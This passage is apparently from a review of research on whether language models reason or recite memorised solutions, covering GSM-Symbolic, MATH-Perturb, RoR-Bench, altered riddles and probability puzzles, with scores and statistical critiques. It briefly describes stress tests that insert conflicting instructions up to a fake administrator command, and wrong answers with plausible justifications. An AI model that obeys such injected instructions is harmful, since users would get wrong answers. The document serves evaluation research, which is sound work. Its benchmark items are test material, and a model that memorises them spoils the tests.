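Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models had trouble with counting, not analogy. To see that a letter has been replaced by the one two places after it, a solver must locate both in the shuffled alphabet. They gave the shuffled-alphabet puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up the letters' positions, and it did about as well as people. It did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it can't have been remembering published puzzles.

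The details of the model's errors also support the counting explanation. When the task was to extend a sequence with a letter two places further on, the model solved only one puzzle out of ten, which was also the only one where it used code to measure the step.

This first comparison was not quite fair, because Webb and colleagues told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its working. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) added the missing controls in the journal version of their reply. Plain GPT-4 did somewhat better when it could write out its working, but it still scored well below people. The version with code scored 22.5% when told not to use code, against 21.7% for plain GPT-4, so the improvement came from running code. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly stated the distance between two nearby letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

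In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) argued that the puzzles don't require counting, because a solver only needs to know which letter follows *b*, not that *b* is the sixth letter of the new alphabet. This is convincing for steps of one letter, but less so for the two-letter steps in half of Webb and colleagues' puzzles. The comprehension check doesn't resolve the question either, because a model could name the letter after *b* by reading the next item in the list, yet fail to notice, unprompted, that two letters in a puzzle are related in this way.

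Another puzzle in the same paper avoids the argument about counting. The solver has to fill in the blank cell, normally the one at the bottom right, in a three-by-three grid of digits. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, although it could locate the blank in all nine positions on a simple grid. People scored 71.5% on the original grids and 77.1% on the altered ones. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, so its performance didn't depend on every feature of the familiar format.

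People's advantage was limited when the letter puzzles also required a further step, such as applying the change to a reversed sequence. On these, people averaged only 36% and GPT-4 27%. Lewis and Mitchell used only simple prompts and did not test models trained specifically to reason.

The two sides' results are compatible. Lewis and Mitchell showed that the GPT models of the time, answering directly, lacked a skill that held up when the alphabet changed, and that most people had it. They did not show which part of the skill was missing. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could often find the rule once a tool handled the positions, which counts against the claim that it was imitating familiar puzzles. Turning letters into numbers may make an unfamiliar problem familiar, but this is still reasoning by the definition used here, because the model worked out a conversion that fits the shuffled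 alphabet in the question. However, a user can infer little from it about the same model without a tool.

### Newer models

All these scores are out of date. A model that can disprove the unit distance conjecture is unlikely to fail at two-digit sums in base 9, and one that can run code can convert between bases exactly.

Later models also tended to fall back on the usual rule. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on questions whose rules contradict what is normally true. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.2% on these questions, against 74.8% on a comparison set, and one with 3 billion scored 36.0% against 64.2%. Both kept about 55% of their original score, so the larger model was more accurate but no less dependent on the usual rules. The paper attributes the errors to recitation based partly on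 the models' written working, which is better evidence than the drop in scores alone. But these are small models, and we can't assume that the leading systems of 2026 would score similarly.

For those systems, a tester would need rule changes that are harder to undo. Wu and colleagues point out that in the logic task, a model could change "headphones" back to "dogs", solve the familiar problem and translate the answer. A similar shortcut is less reliable in ThonPy. Subtracting 1 from every index works for lists but gives wrong results for dictionaries, which look items up by key and work as usual. A model that applies the shortcut everywhere will make errors that the tester can predict.

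## Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details

New names and numbers change a word problem much less than a new number base changes arithmetic. The method of solution stays the same, and a computer can produce thousands of variants with correct answers. A model that solves the original but fails the variants may have remembered the original, but there are other possible explanations. The best-known experiment of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, has led to a long argument about whether its new questions were harder and whether the drops in accuracy were larger than chance would produce.

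### Turning a word problem into a template

A *template* is a word problem with blanks in place of names and numbers, and a formula that computes the answer from whatever fills the blanks. Suppose the source problem is "Maya bakes 24 muffins, packs them in boxes of 6 and sells each box for \$5. How much does Maya earn?" She fills four boxes and earns \$20.

The tester first marks everything that can vary, which here means the name, the food, the number baked ($n$), the number per box ($k$) and the price ($p$). Each number then gets a range, say 12 to 60 for $n$, 3 to 8 for $k$ and 3 to 9 for $p$. Some combinations make no sense, since 25 muffins don't fill boxes of 6, so the tester adds the condition that $k$ must divide $n$. The answer is

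$$A = \frac{n}{k} \times p.$$

One instance makes only a surface edit, with Omar baking rolls and the numbers unchanged, so the answer is still \$20. Another adds a parameter edit. Lena bakes 48 scones, packs them in boxes of 4 and sells each box for \$7, which gives $12 \times 7 = 84$ dollars.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 100 templates this way from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. A program checked that no original number remained in the template's text, that the original numbers met the conditions, and that the formula produced the original answer from them. People then read ten random instances of each template. After testing the models, the researchers also reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

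These checks are good at catching a wrong answer key, but they don't ensure that the new questions are as easy as the old ones. Lena's question requires $12 \times 7$, while Maya's requires only $4 \times 5$. The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as their example also uses larger numbers than its source problem, in which a boy has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it could never produce the original question.

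### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 questions from each of 100 templates and arranged the 5,000 questions in 50 sets of 100. They tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, with eight solved examples before each question.

Accuracy varied from set to set, although the sets differed only in names and numbers. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Average accuracy was lower on the new questions than on the 100 originals for 22 of the 25 models. When the researchers changed only the names, accuracy stayed close to the original level. Changing only the numbers lowered it further and made it vary more.

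GSM-Symbolic also makes the questions longer by adding clauses. In one question, a phone call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs \$31. An added clause lowers the price to \$0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the answer becomes \$24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill above \$10, and the answer becomes \$18.

The last set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$ kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Some drops exceeded 65 percentage points. The scores of four models, in per cent, show how differently the edits affected weak and strong ones:

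| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from these results that the language models of the time were not capable of formal reasoning. They defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. They suspected that the models instead matched each question to similar ones in their training data and reproduced the steps.

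The variation between sets is weak evidence for this. Suppose a model has an 82% chance of answering any question correctly, as Phi-3.5-mini roughly did. By chance alone, its score on a set of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100}} \approx 0.038,$$

or 3.8 percentage points. Among 50 such sets, the best and the worst would typically lie about 17 points apart, which is more than the observed 15. The analysis in ICLR Blogposts makes this objection, and adds that chance variation is greatest when a model is right half the time. Scores should therefore vary more as harder questions push accuracy down towards 50%, whether or not the model is matching patterns.

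Mirzadeh and colleagues reply, in a later version of their paper, that an ideal reasoner should get every renamed copy of a question right if it understands the question and every copy wrong if it doesn't, rather than varying like a weighted coin. Gemma2-9b didn't do this even when only the names changed, so it was inconsistent, but the result doesn't show why. The researchers accept that people also make occasional slips, although they expect very few on such simple questions.

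The added clauses are weak evidence for a different reason. They were meant to make the questions harder, and even a model that reasons correctly will make more mistakes when there are more steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, but they also note that one clause may not add exactly one step. In the phone example, the second clause adds both a condition to check and a percentage to compute.

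### Testing the number effect again

The drop in scores after changing names and numbers is most directly relevant to whether models memorized the questions. A simple comparison of each model's two scores shows few significant differences, because the margin of error is wide with only 100 original questions. In the ICLR Blogposts analysis, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better.

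Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and used a more suitable method. The 50 instances of a template are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that finds the muffin problem easy will probably solve most of its copies. A *mixed-effects model* takes this into account. (It is a statistical model of the answers, not another language model.) It estimates one effect of the edit that applies to all templates, while letting each template have its own level of difficulty. In the usual shorthand, the formula is

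$$\text{Correct} \sim \text{Variant} + (1 \mid \text{Id}).$$

"Correct" records whether the language model got a question right. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new instance. "Id" identifies the template, and $(1 \mid \text{Id})$, the *random intercept*, gives each template its own starting point. Written out, the chance $p$ of a correct answer to a question from template $j$ satisfies

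$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Variant} + u_j.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the typical difficulty of an original question, $u_j$ is how much easier or harder template $j$ is, and $\beta_1$ is the effect of the edit. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so the edit multiplies those odds by $e^{\beta_1}$. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 this factor was 0.50. If the model would get a template's original question right 95% of the time, the edit lowers the odds from 19 to 9.5 and the chance of a correct answer to about 90%, while a 40% chance falls to 25%.

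To find out how certain each estimate was, Długosz and colleagues refitted the formula 2,000 times for each model, each time using 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. They drew whole templates rather than single questions so that all the copies of a problem stayed together.

Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, and all eight got worse. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only Phi-2's change remained significant.

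The other 12 models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new questions, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 fell by 6.7 points, though its drop was not statistically significant. This suggests that the new questions were harder for these models, but all 20 were tested on the same 100 original questions, so the whole pattern could have arisen because those originals were unusually easy.

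The rerun also casts doubt on the largest drop in the original results. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Gemma-7b fell from 50.0% to 25.6%, while Długosz and colleagues saw it fall from 48.0% to 47.7%. The original paper also gives 25.6% for a version of Gemma-7b further trained to follow instructions, which looks like a mix-up in the table. Długosz and colleagues think changed model versions are the most likely reason for most such differences.

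### Larger numbers and different causes

Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range of numbers did not grow significantly, but Długosz and colleagues found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. Counting the numbers up to any given size, the shares in the two sets differed by as much as 12 percentage points. To measure the burden this places on a model, they added up the logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question:

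$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n.$$

Each extra digit in a number adds about one unit to this measure. They then put the measure into the formula alongside "Variant" to account for errors due to the size of the numbers.

With this addition, the effect of the edit was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Even in those four, larger numbers probably explain only part of the effect. In Gemma-2b, for example, the factor moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of the estimated effect remained but became less certain.

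Mirzadeh and colleagues had offered evidence that arithmetic errors did not cause the drop in accuracy. They extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If a problem takes four such equations, the chance of getting all of them right falls from $0.989^4 \approx 95.7\%$ to $0.983^4 \approx 93.4\%$, a loss of about 2 points, while the model's accuracy fell by about 8. For a weaker model, arithmetic errors could explain more of the drop. The analysis in ICLR Blogposts estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would lose 4.5 points on the toy problem from the larger ranges alone, which is close to its overall drop of 5.9, but this estimate covers only one template.

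To look for other causes, Długosz and colleagues gave the eight affected models solved examples in different formats. Some used new wording, some listed the given quantities under headings, and others asked the model to write a short program that a computer would then run. The results differed between models:

- Phi-2 still did worse on the new questions when it answered in words, but not when it wrote programs. Długosz and colleagues infer that it could find the method but not do the arithmetic.
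- Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the examples listed the quantities under headings, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which thing.
- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B had a significant drop only with the original wording of the examples, and the size of the numbers didn't explain it. These are the two models for which Długosz and colleagues see no better explanation than learned patterns.
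- Llama-3-8B often gave no answer at all in the new formats, perhaps because it couldn't follow the format and solve the problem at the same time.

These diagnoses are tentative, as Długosz and colleagues acknowledge, and the one for Phi-2 seems incomplete. Writing programs raised its score on the new questions from 39.7% to 66.6%, but its score on the originals only from 60.0% to 63.0%. A model that bad at arithmetic should have had trouble with the originals too. The larger numbers in the new questions can't account for the difference, because Phi-2's drop remained highly significant after the adjustment for them. Phi-2 may have memorized some of the original answers, or the sums that lead to them, and so had less need to calculate. If so, it relied partly on memory even though it could apply the method.

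### When an irrelevant clause is ambiguous

In the ICLR Blogposts analysis, the drop in performance from GSM8K to GSM-NoOp was statistically significant for all 25 models.

A model that recited the solution to the source problem would ignore an irrelevant clause added to it and still get the answer right, so the failures must come from some other habit. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training problems contain only the information needed to solve them, so models learn to turn every statement into an operation. This still counts as recitation, but of a habit that suits school problems in general, much like expecting every riddle to contain a trick.

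A more charitable explanation is that people usually mention details because they matter, so a model may reasonably treat the clause as something the user wants taken into account. Maya's earnings don't change if four of her muffins have blue wrappers, but they might if those four are burnt and she can't sell them.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses. With all 945, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. With those 117, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

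Some of the rejected clauses clearly did matter. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which changes his total. But the filter may also have removed fair questions. If a clause misleads one language model into using it, another may call it ambiguous and reject it, so the filter could have kept only the clauses that models handle well. The two AI judges often disagreed, and one kept 12% of the clauses while the other kept 36%, but the drops disappeared under both.

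Ambiguity doesn't excuse every failure in the original experiment either. In one question, some kiwis are described as small, which doesn't change how many there are. Another question is about what a shopper should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is \$291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered \$261.90. Without the full set of questions, nobody can say how many of the clauses were as clear as these two.

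### Increasing the severity step by step

Most of these experiments apply each edit at only one strength. A *graded perturbation ladder* makes the same kind of edit progressively stronger to find the point at which a model fails. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) built one from the 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used.

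Six families of edits leave the correct answer unchanged: paraphrases, typing errors, altered formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. Each has five levels. For most families, the level depends on how much of the text has changed, but for conflicting instructions it depends on how forceful they are, from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator. A seventh family makes the question unanswerable, so the model should point out the problem instead of giving a number. After automatic checks, 4,473 test questions remained.

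Golsefid summarizes each family by its *collapse point*, the lowest level $k$ at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the unedited problems:

$$\text{CP} = \min\{k : \text{acc}(L_k) < 0.80 \times \text{acc}(L_0)\}.$$

The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed on paraphrases, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences or padding. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of padding, and the small Phi4-mini collapsed at the second level of typing errors. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, but the two stronger ones did so only at the highest level.

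The original numbers stay the same throughout, so the arithmetic gets no harder. But as with any invariance test, a model could pass from memory, so the results show only that the stronger models could cope with distracting or untidy text. Failures under conflicting instructions are also hard to interpret, because a model that uses the wrong operation when told to may still have understood the problem.

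The unanswerable questions are more informative about recitation. The four models flagged missing essential information in 92% to 95% of cases. The three larger models flagged impossible premises in only 7% to 8% of cases, and otherwise usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. The prompt's request for a numerical answer may have encouraged this, but it didn't stop the models from flagging missing information. They seem to have flagged a problem when they couldn't apply the usual method, but not when they could apply it and it made no sense.

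### Which effects remain in stronger models

Changing only the names and numbers in school maths problems now has little effect on models' accuracy. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, tested models including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the GSM-Symbolic questions and found that accuracy fell by only about 0.5 to 3.5 points. It fell further, mostly by 7 to 11 points, when they also rewrote the story around the numbers, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers discarded many of the rewritten questions that three other models all answered correctly.

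Irrelevant information also harms strong models less, even in harder tasks. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 useless rules to logic puzzles, and accuracy fell less for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 than for most other models. In a separate check on a weaker model, lengthening the text without adding the misleading rules had little effect, so the content of the rules caused most of the harm.

Results on typing errors conflict. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took four standard tests and, in 10% of the words, replaced one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. GPT-5.4's score fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and with its "thinking" mode on, from 90.5% to 75.8%. In the open models they tested, filler words such as "um" had almost no effect. By contrast, typing errors hardly affected Golsefid's stronger models. One likely reason is that Golsefid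 used only questions whose numbers and meaning the errors had left intact. On the mathematics problems used by Zhu and colleagues, damaged numbers caused most of the failures, and an error in a number can change the question itself.

Edits that keep the answer the same can still cause errors on harder mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of leading models losing accuracy on competition problems after edits such as renaming, rephrasing and added distractions. Some of these edits deliberately exploit expert knowledge of a problem, so the examples show that such failures occur but not how often.

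### What a drop after number changes can show

A reliable drop shows that a model's score on the published questions overstates how well it handles the same kind of question with other numbers. This matters to anyone who plans to use the model, whatever the cause. But the drop alone can't show that the model recited the originals, or that it can't reason. The new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, just as a student may make more slips with three-digit numbers than with two-digit ones while understanding both problems equally well.

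As with the base-9 sums, testers can learn more about the cause from the wrong answers than from the score. If a model answers Lena's question about the scones with \$20, the answer to Maya's, it has probably remembered the source problem. If it answers \$74, it has probably multiplied 12 by 7 incorrectly. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* relies on the same distinction. Its edit changes a single number slightly, which keeps the arithmetic about equally hard, and leaves years, fractions and ordinals such as "3rd" unchanged. Testers can also let the model write a program, as Długosz and colleagues did, or compare its results on the original problems with its results on entirely new ones of the same kind, as in the GSM1k test.

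If accuracy doesn't drop, the model can't be relying mainly on stored answers. As in the bat-and-ball puzzle, though, it could still be reciting a method. A model that has learned to divide the first number by the second and multiply by the third will get all the bakery questions right without working out whether the price is per box or per muffin. Suppose Maya still packs 24 muffins in boxes of 6, but now sells each muffin for \$5 instead of each box. She earns \$120, but the learned method still gives \$20.

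## Changing a problem so that its usual solution fails

Pricing Maya's muffins singly is a premise edit, the kind of change that can catch a model reciting a method.

Changing a problem so that its usual solution fails is the edit that matters most to anyone who wants advice from a model. A government's question about a joint slowdown will combine details that no earlier text has combined, so a model is unlikely to have memorized an answer to it. But the model may well fall back on a standard kind of answer, such as recommending a treaty with inspections. Stating that inspections can't detect cheating would expose this, while lengthening the government's lead from six months to seven wouldn't.

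Changing a problem so that it needs a new solution may also make it harder. Researchers first accepted this drawback and later found ways to avoid it.

### Competition problems with a harder twist

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from 279 problems at the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two versions of each. The original method still solves the "simple" version, which usually differs only in its numbers. It fails on the "hard" version, although the wording stays close to the original. Both versions have new answers, and a second person checked each one. The test did not let models run code, because a short program that tries every possibility would have solved many of the problems.

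In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible trios, and ten are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is $10/120 = 1/12$.

In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the question is how likely it is that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The trio must still be consecutive, but now the second presenter must also be the one in the middle, which happens a third of the time:

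$$\frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{36}.$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred that all three had to sit together, but treated this as the only condition and answered 1/12. It was right in half of its 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. Here are five of them, with accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
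|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The simple edits had little effect on most models, but they exposed one clear case of memorization. MATH has a training set and a test set. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of them after a simple edit. On the test problems, it scored 5.2% before the edit and 7.8% after. For o1-mini, neither the simple nor the hard edits caused a drop confined to the training set. Its trouble with the hard versions therefore didn't depend on which set a problem came from, as one would expect if it was reciting general methods or finding the new problems harder.

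The second explanation is a serious possibility because Huang and colleagues deliberately made the hard versions harder. Their annotators raised the degree of polynomials, removed helpful symmetries and made some numbers too large for anyone to work through every case. A model that checked every condition carefully would still get some of these problems wrong.

### Looking for the old method in the errors

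To separate the two explanations, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors per model on hard versions of problems whose original or simple version the model had solved. They attributed 40% of these errors to memory for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In these cases the model had ignored the changed condition or had used the original technique without checking whether it still applied.

These percentages represent eight and five errors. With so few, the true share for o1-mini could be between about 20% and 65%. If the true share is 40%, o1-mini recited on roughly 8% of the hard problems. If it had solved all of those, it would have scored about 87%, still about 7 points below its score on the originals. On this estimate, recitation accounts for about half the drop, and greater difficulty probably accounts for much of the rest.

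For 15 of the 18 models, less than 10% of the errors on the hard versions repeated the original problem's answer. Recitation could still have been common, because a recited method applied to new numbers usually produces a new wrong answer.

Sometimes memory of the original problem affects only the last step. One original problem asks for all integers $n$ that satisfy an equation. Its hard version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest such integer, which is 10. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, as if the problem still asked for all of them.

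Huang and colleagues also tried showing each model the original problem and its solution before asking the edited one. This helped nearly all the models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected between 24% and 40% of the large commercial models' earlier errors, since the old solution often contained useful mathematics. But it also misled them on many problems they had previously solved, and most of the 18 models gained less than 5 points overall. Giving a model a precedent along with a question carries the same risk if the precedent differs from the question in one important respect.

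### Making the changed problem easier

If the edited version of a problem is easier than the original, extra difficulty can't explain a drop in a model's accuracy. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test built largely from problems that became easier when edited. Seventeen people collected brain-teasers and children's puzzles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that it needed a completely different solution. Changing only the numbers was not enough. The test has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images.

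In one pair of problems, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after $300/130$ hours, or about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet, but o1, then one of OpenAI's best models, still gave the usual solution.

On the text problems, o1 scored 86.1% on the originals and 29.9% on the edited versions. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. The average drop across all the models was 52 points. The image problems, many of which show famous optical illusions, gave a similar result. The OpenAI models that did best on the original images and very badly on the edited ones were also much more likely to name the illusion an image came from, which may help explain their errors.

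A model might reasonably take "away from each other" for a slip and answer the question that the user probably meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that guaranteed the problem was correct and told the model to follow its literal meaning. The added sentence raised o1's score on the edited text problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, but the average gap between original and edited problems narrowed only from 52 to 47 points. Mistaking the edits for typos therefore explains a small part of the failure. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, and some models became so literal that they disputed the meaning of "fair" when asked whether a game was fair.

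Examples also helped only a little. Showing nine leading models the original problem and its solution raised their scores on the edited versions by about 5 points on average. Showing them five other edited problems with solutions, which should have warned them that the usual solution might fail, raised their scores by about 10 points.

The models did worst on 32 edited text problems with no solution, such as finding an odd ball with an inaccurate balance. Without extra help, o1 recognized 13.8% of these and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. Memory of the original puzzles doesn't explain all of these failures, because models also miss flaws in problems that aren't edits of famous ones. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes SOOHAK, a set of problems that mathematicians wrote from scratch. No model spotted the flaw in even half of its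 99 problems with missing assumptions or contradictions. The models seem to treat questions in general as if they must have an answer. Larger models and longer reasoning improved scores on the solvable problems but not on the flawed ones.

### Riddles with the trick removed

An edited problem may seem easier to the person who wrote it but not be easier for other people. The adults whom Fascendini and colleagues tested did much better on the altered riddles than on the originals, so the altered riddles were easier, at least for people. A general increase in difficulty therefore can't explain why the models did worse on them.

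The human comparison has one weakness. Each adult answered three riddles and three altered copies in random order, while the models saw each question by itself. A person who finds that one question has a plain answer may stop expecting a trick in the next. This could explain some of the adults' advantage on the altered copies, but it can't explain why the models so often brought up a trick that wasn't there.

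The models' average scores hide large differences between them. The last column of this table comes from a memory check in which the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word.

| Model | Originals correct (%) | Altered copies correct (%) | Originals recalled almost word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
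| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |

Among the nine models, those that recalled more riddles also solved more of the originals. This is weak evidence of recitation, because a stronger model may be better at both remembering and reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues also analyzed individual riddles, using a statistical model that accounted for differences in overall accuracy between models and between riddles. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered copy were 0.76 times as high. If the model would otherwise have solved each version half the time, it would solve the original 59% of the time and the altered copy 43% of the time.

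General ability can't easily explain this pattern, because a more able model should do better on both versions. Recitation would produce it, since the remembered answer is right for the original and wrong for the altered copy. But a model that remembers a riddle doesn't have to recite its solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far more of the altered copies.

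In all these tests, the researchers left extended reasoning off and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. A model therefore had little room to start with the horse solution and then correct it based on the word "Monday".

### A game show with the opposite answer

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested models from eight companies on probability problems, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and found that the reasoning made a clear difference. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. The second set does not consist of edited versions of the first, so the gap could reflect difficulty as much as recitation.

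Avena and colleagues retold famous paradoxes as different stories with the same probabilities. With one exception, the models solved the famous versions almost perfectly, and their performance fell by more than 20% on average when the stories changed. The failures on this invariance test suggest that some of the original successes came from recognizing the puzzle. Stronger models sometimes named the source despite the new story, so the drop may understate how much they relied on recognition. But an unfamiliar story can also be harder to follow, which could explain part of the drop.

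One of the new stories reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with an animal behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, which is famous because most people expect switching to make no difference.

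In the edited game, two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car. The contestant wants one particular sheep, the "golden" one, because a billionaire will pay a fortune for it. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors at random from those with a sheep behind them, and the contestant sees that it is the ordinary one. The first choice had an equal chance of being each of the three:

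- If it was the golden sheep, the host had only the ordinary sheep to show, so he was certain to show it.
- If it was the car, he could show either sheep, so he had a one-half chance of showing the ordinary one.
- If it was the ordinary sheep, he would have had to show the golden one, which didn't happen.

The probability that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times 0} = \frac{2}{3},$$

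and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching. The design is a good one because the recited answer is the exact opposite of the correct one, so a tester can recognize it at once. But it is a single problem, and "switch" is also one of only three possible replies, so a model could have reached it through a mistake in the calculation.

Written reasoning made little difference on the textbook exercises. On the counterintuitive problems, it improved the scores of every model except Mistral Large 3, and the best result, 84%, came from ChatGPT 5.4 with its thinking mode on. The models that did worst on the disguised paradoxes were also running without written reasoning. But written reasoning did not clearly protect models from bad suggestions. When the researchers added a wrong answer to the prompt, with a plausible justification written by another model, average accuracy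 fell by about a third. A user who describes a situation and then argues for a favourite option may create the same problem.

### Whether longer thinking is enough

Early reasoning models did not have this advantage. On RoR-Bench in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% on the edited problems with its thinking mode on and 26.8% with it off. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and the open model Qwen3-32B applied familiar solutions to altered competition problems and puzzles, and argues that this happened even when they fully understood the changed condition.

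Later that year Mukhopadhyay and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with their 149 altered logic puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of them, while GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning at length, solved 29.5%. Of the two models, o3 alone solved 48 puzzles and GPT-4o alone solved three. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning.

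The most informative results on recent models come from Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*. They wrote problems about 72 physical processes, mostly in the atmosphere, where a standard formula works under some conditions and fails under others. For example, a small rise in carbon dioxide adds warming roughly in proportion to the rise. For a larger rise, the extra heating in watts per square metre is

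$$\Delta F = 5.35 \,\ln\frac{C}{C_0},$$

where $C_0$ is the old concentration and $C$ the new one. If the concentration doubles from 280 parts per million, the correct answer is 3.71, while extending the proportional rule gives 5.35.

Each problem comes in four versions. The standard formula works in the first version but fails in the second because one condition has changed. The third version adds the correct formula to the second, and the fourth adds only a warning that the standard formula doesn't apply. These last two versions help show whether the model knew a better method, a question that doesn't come up with the riddles.

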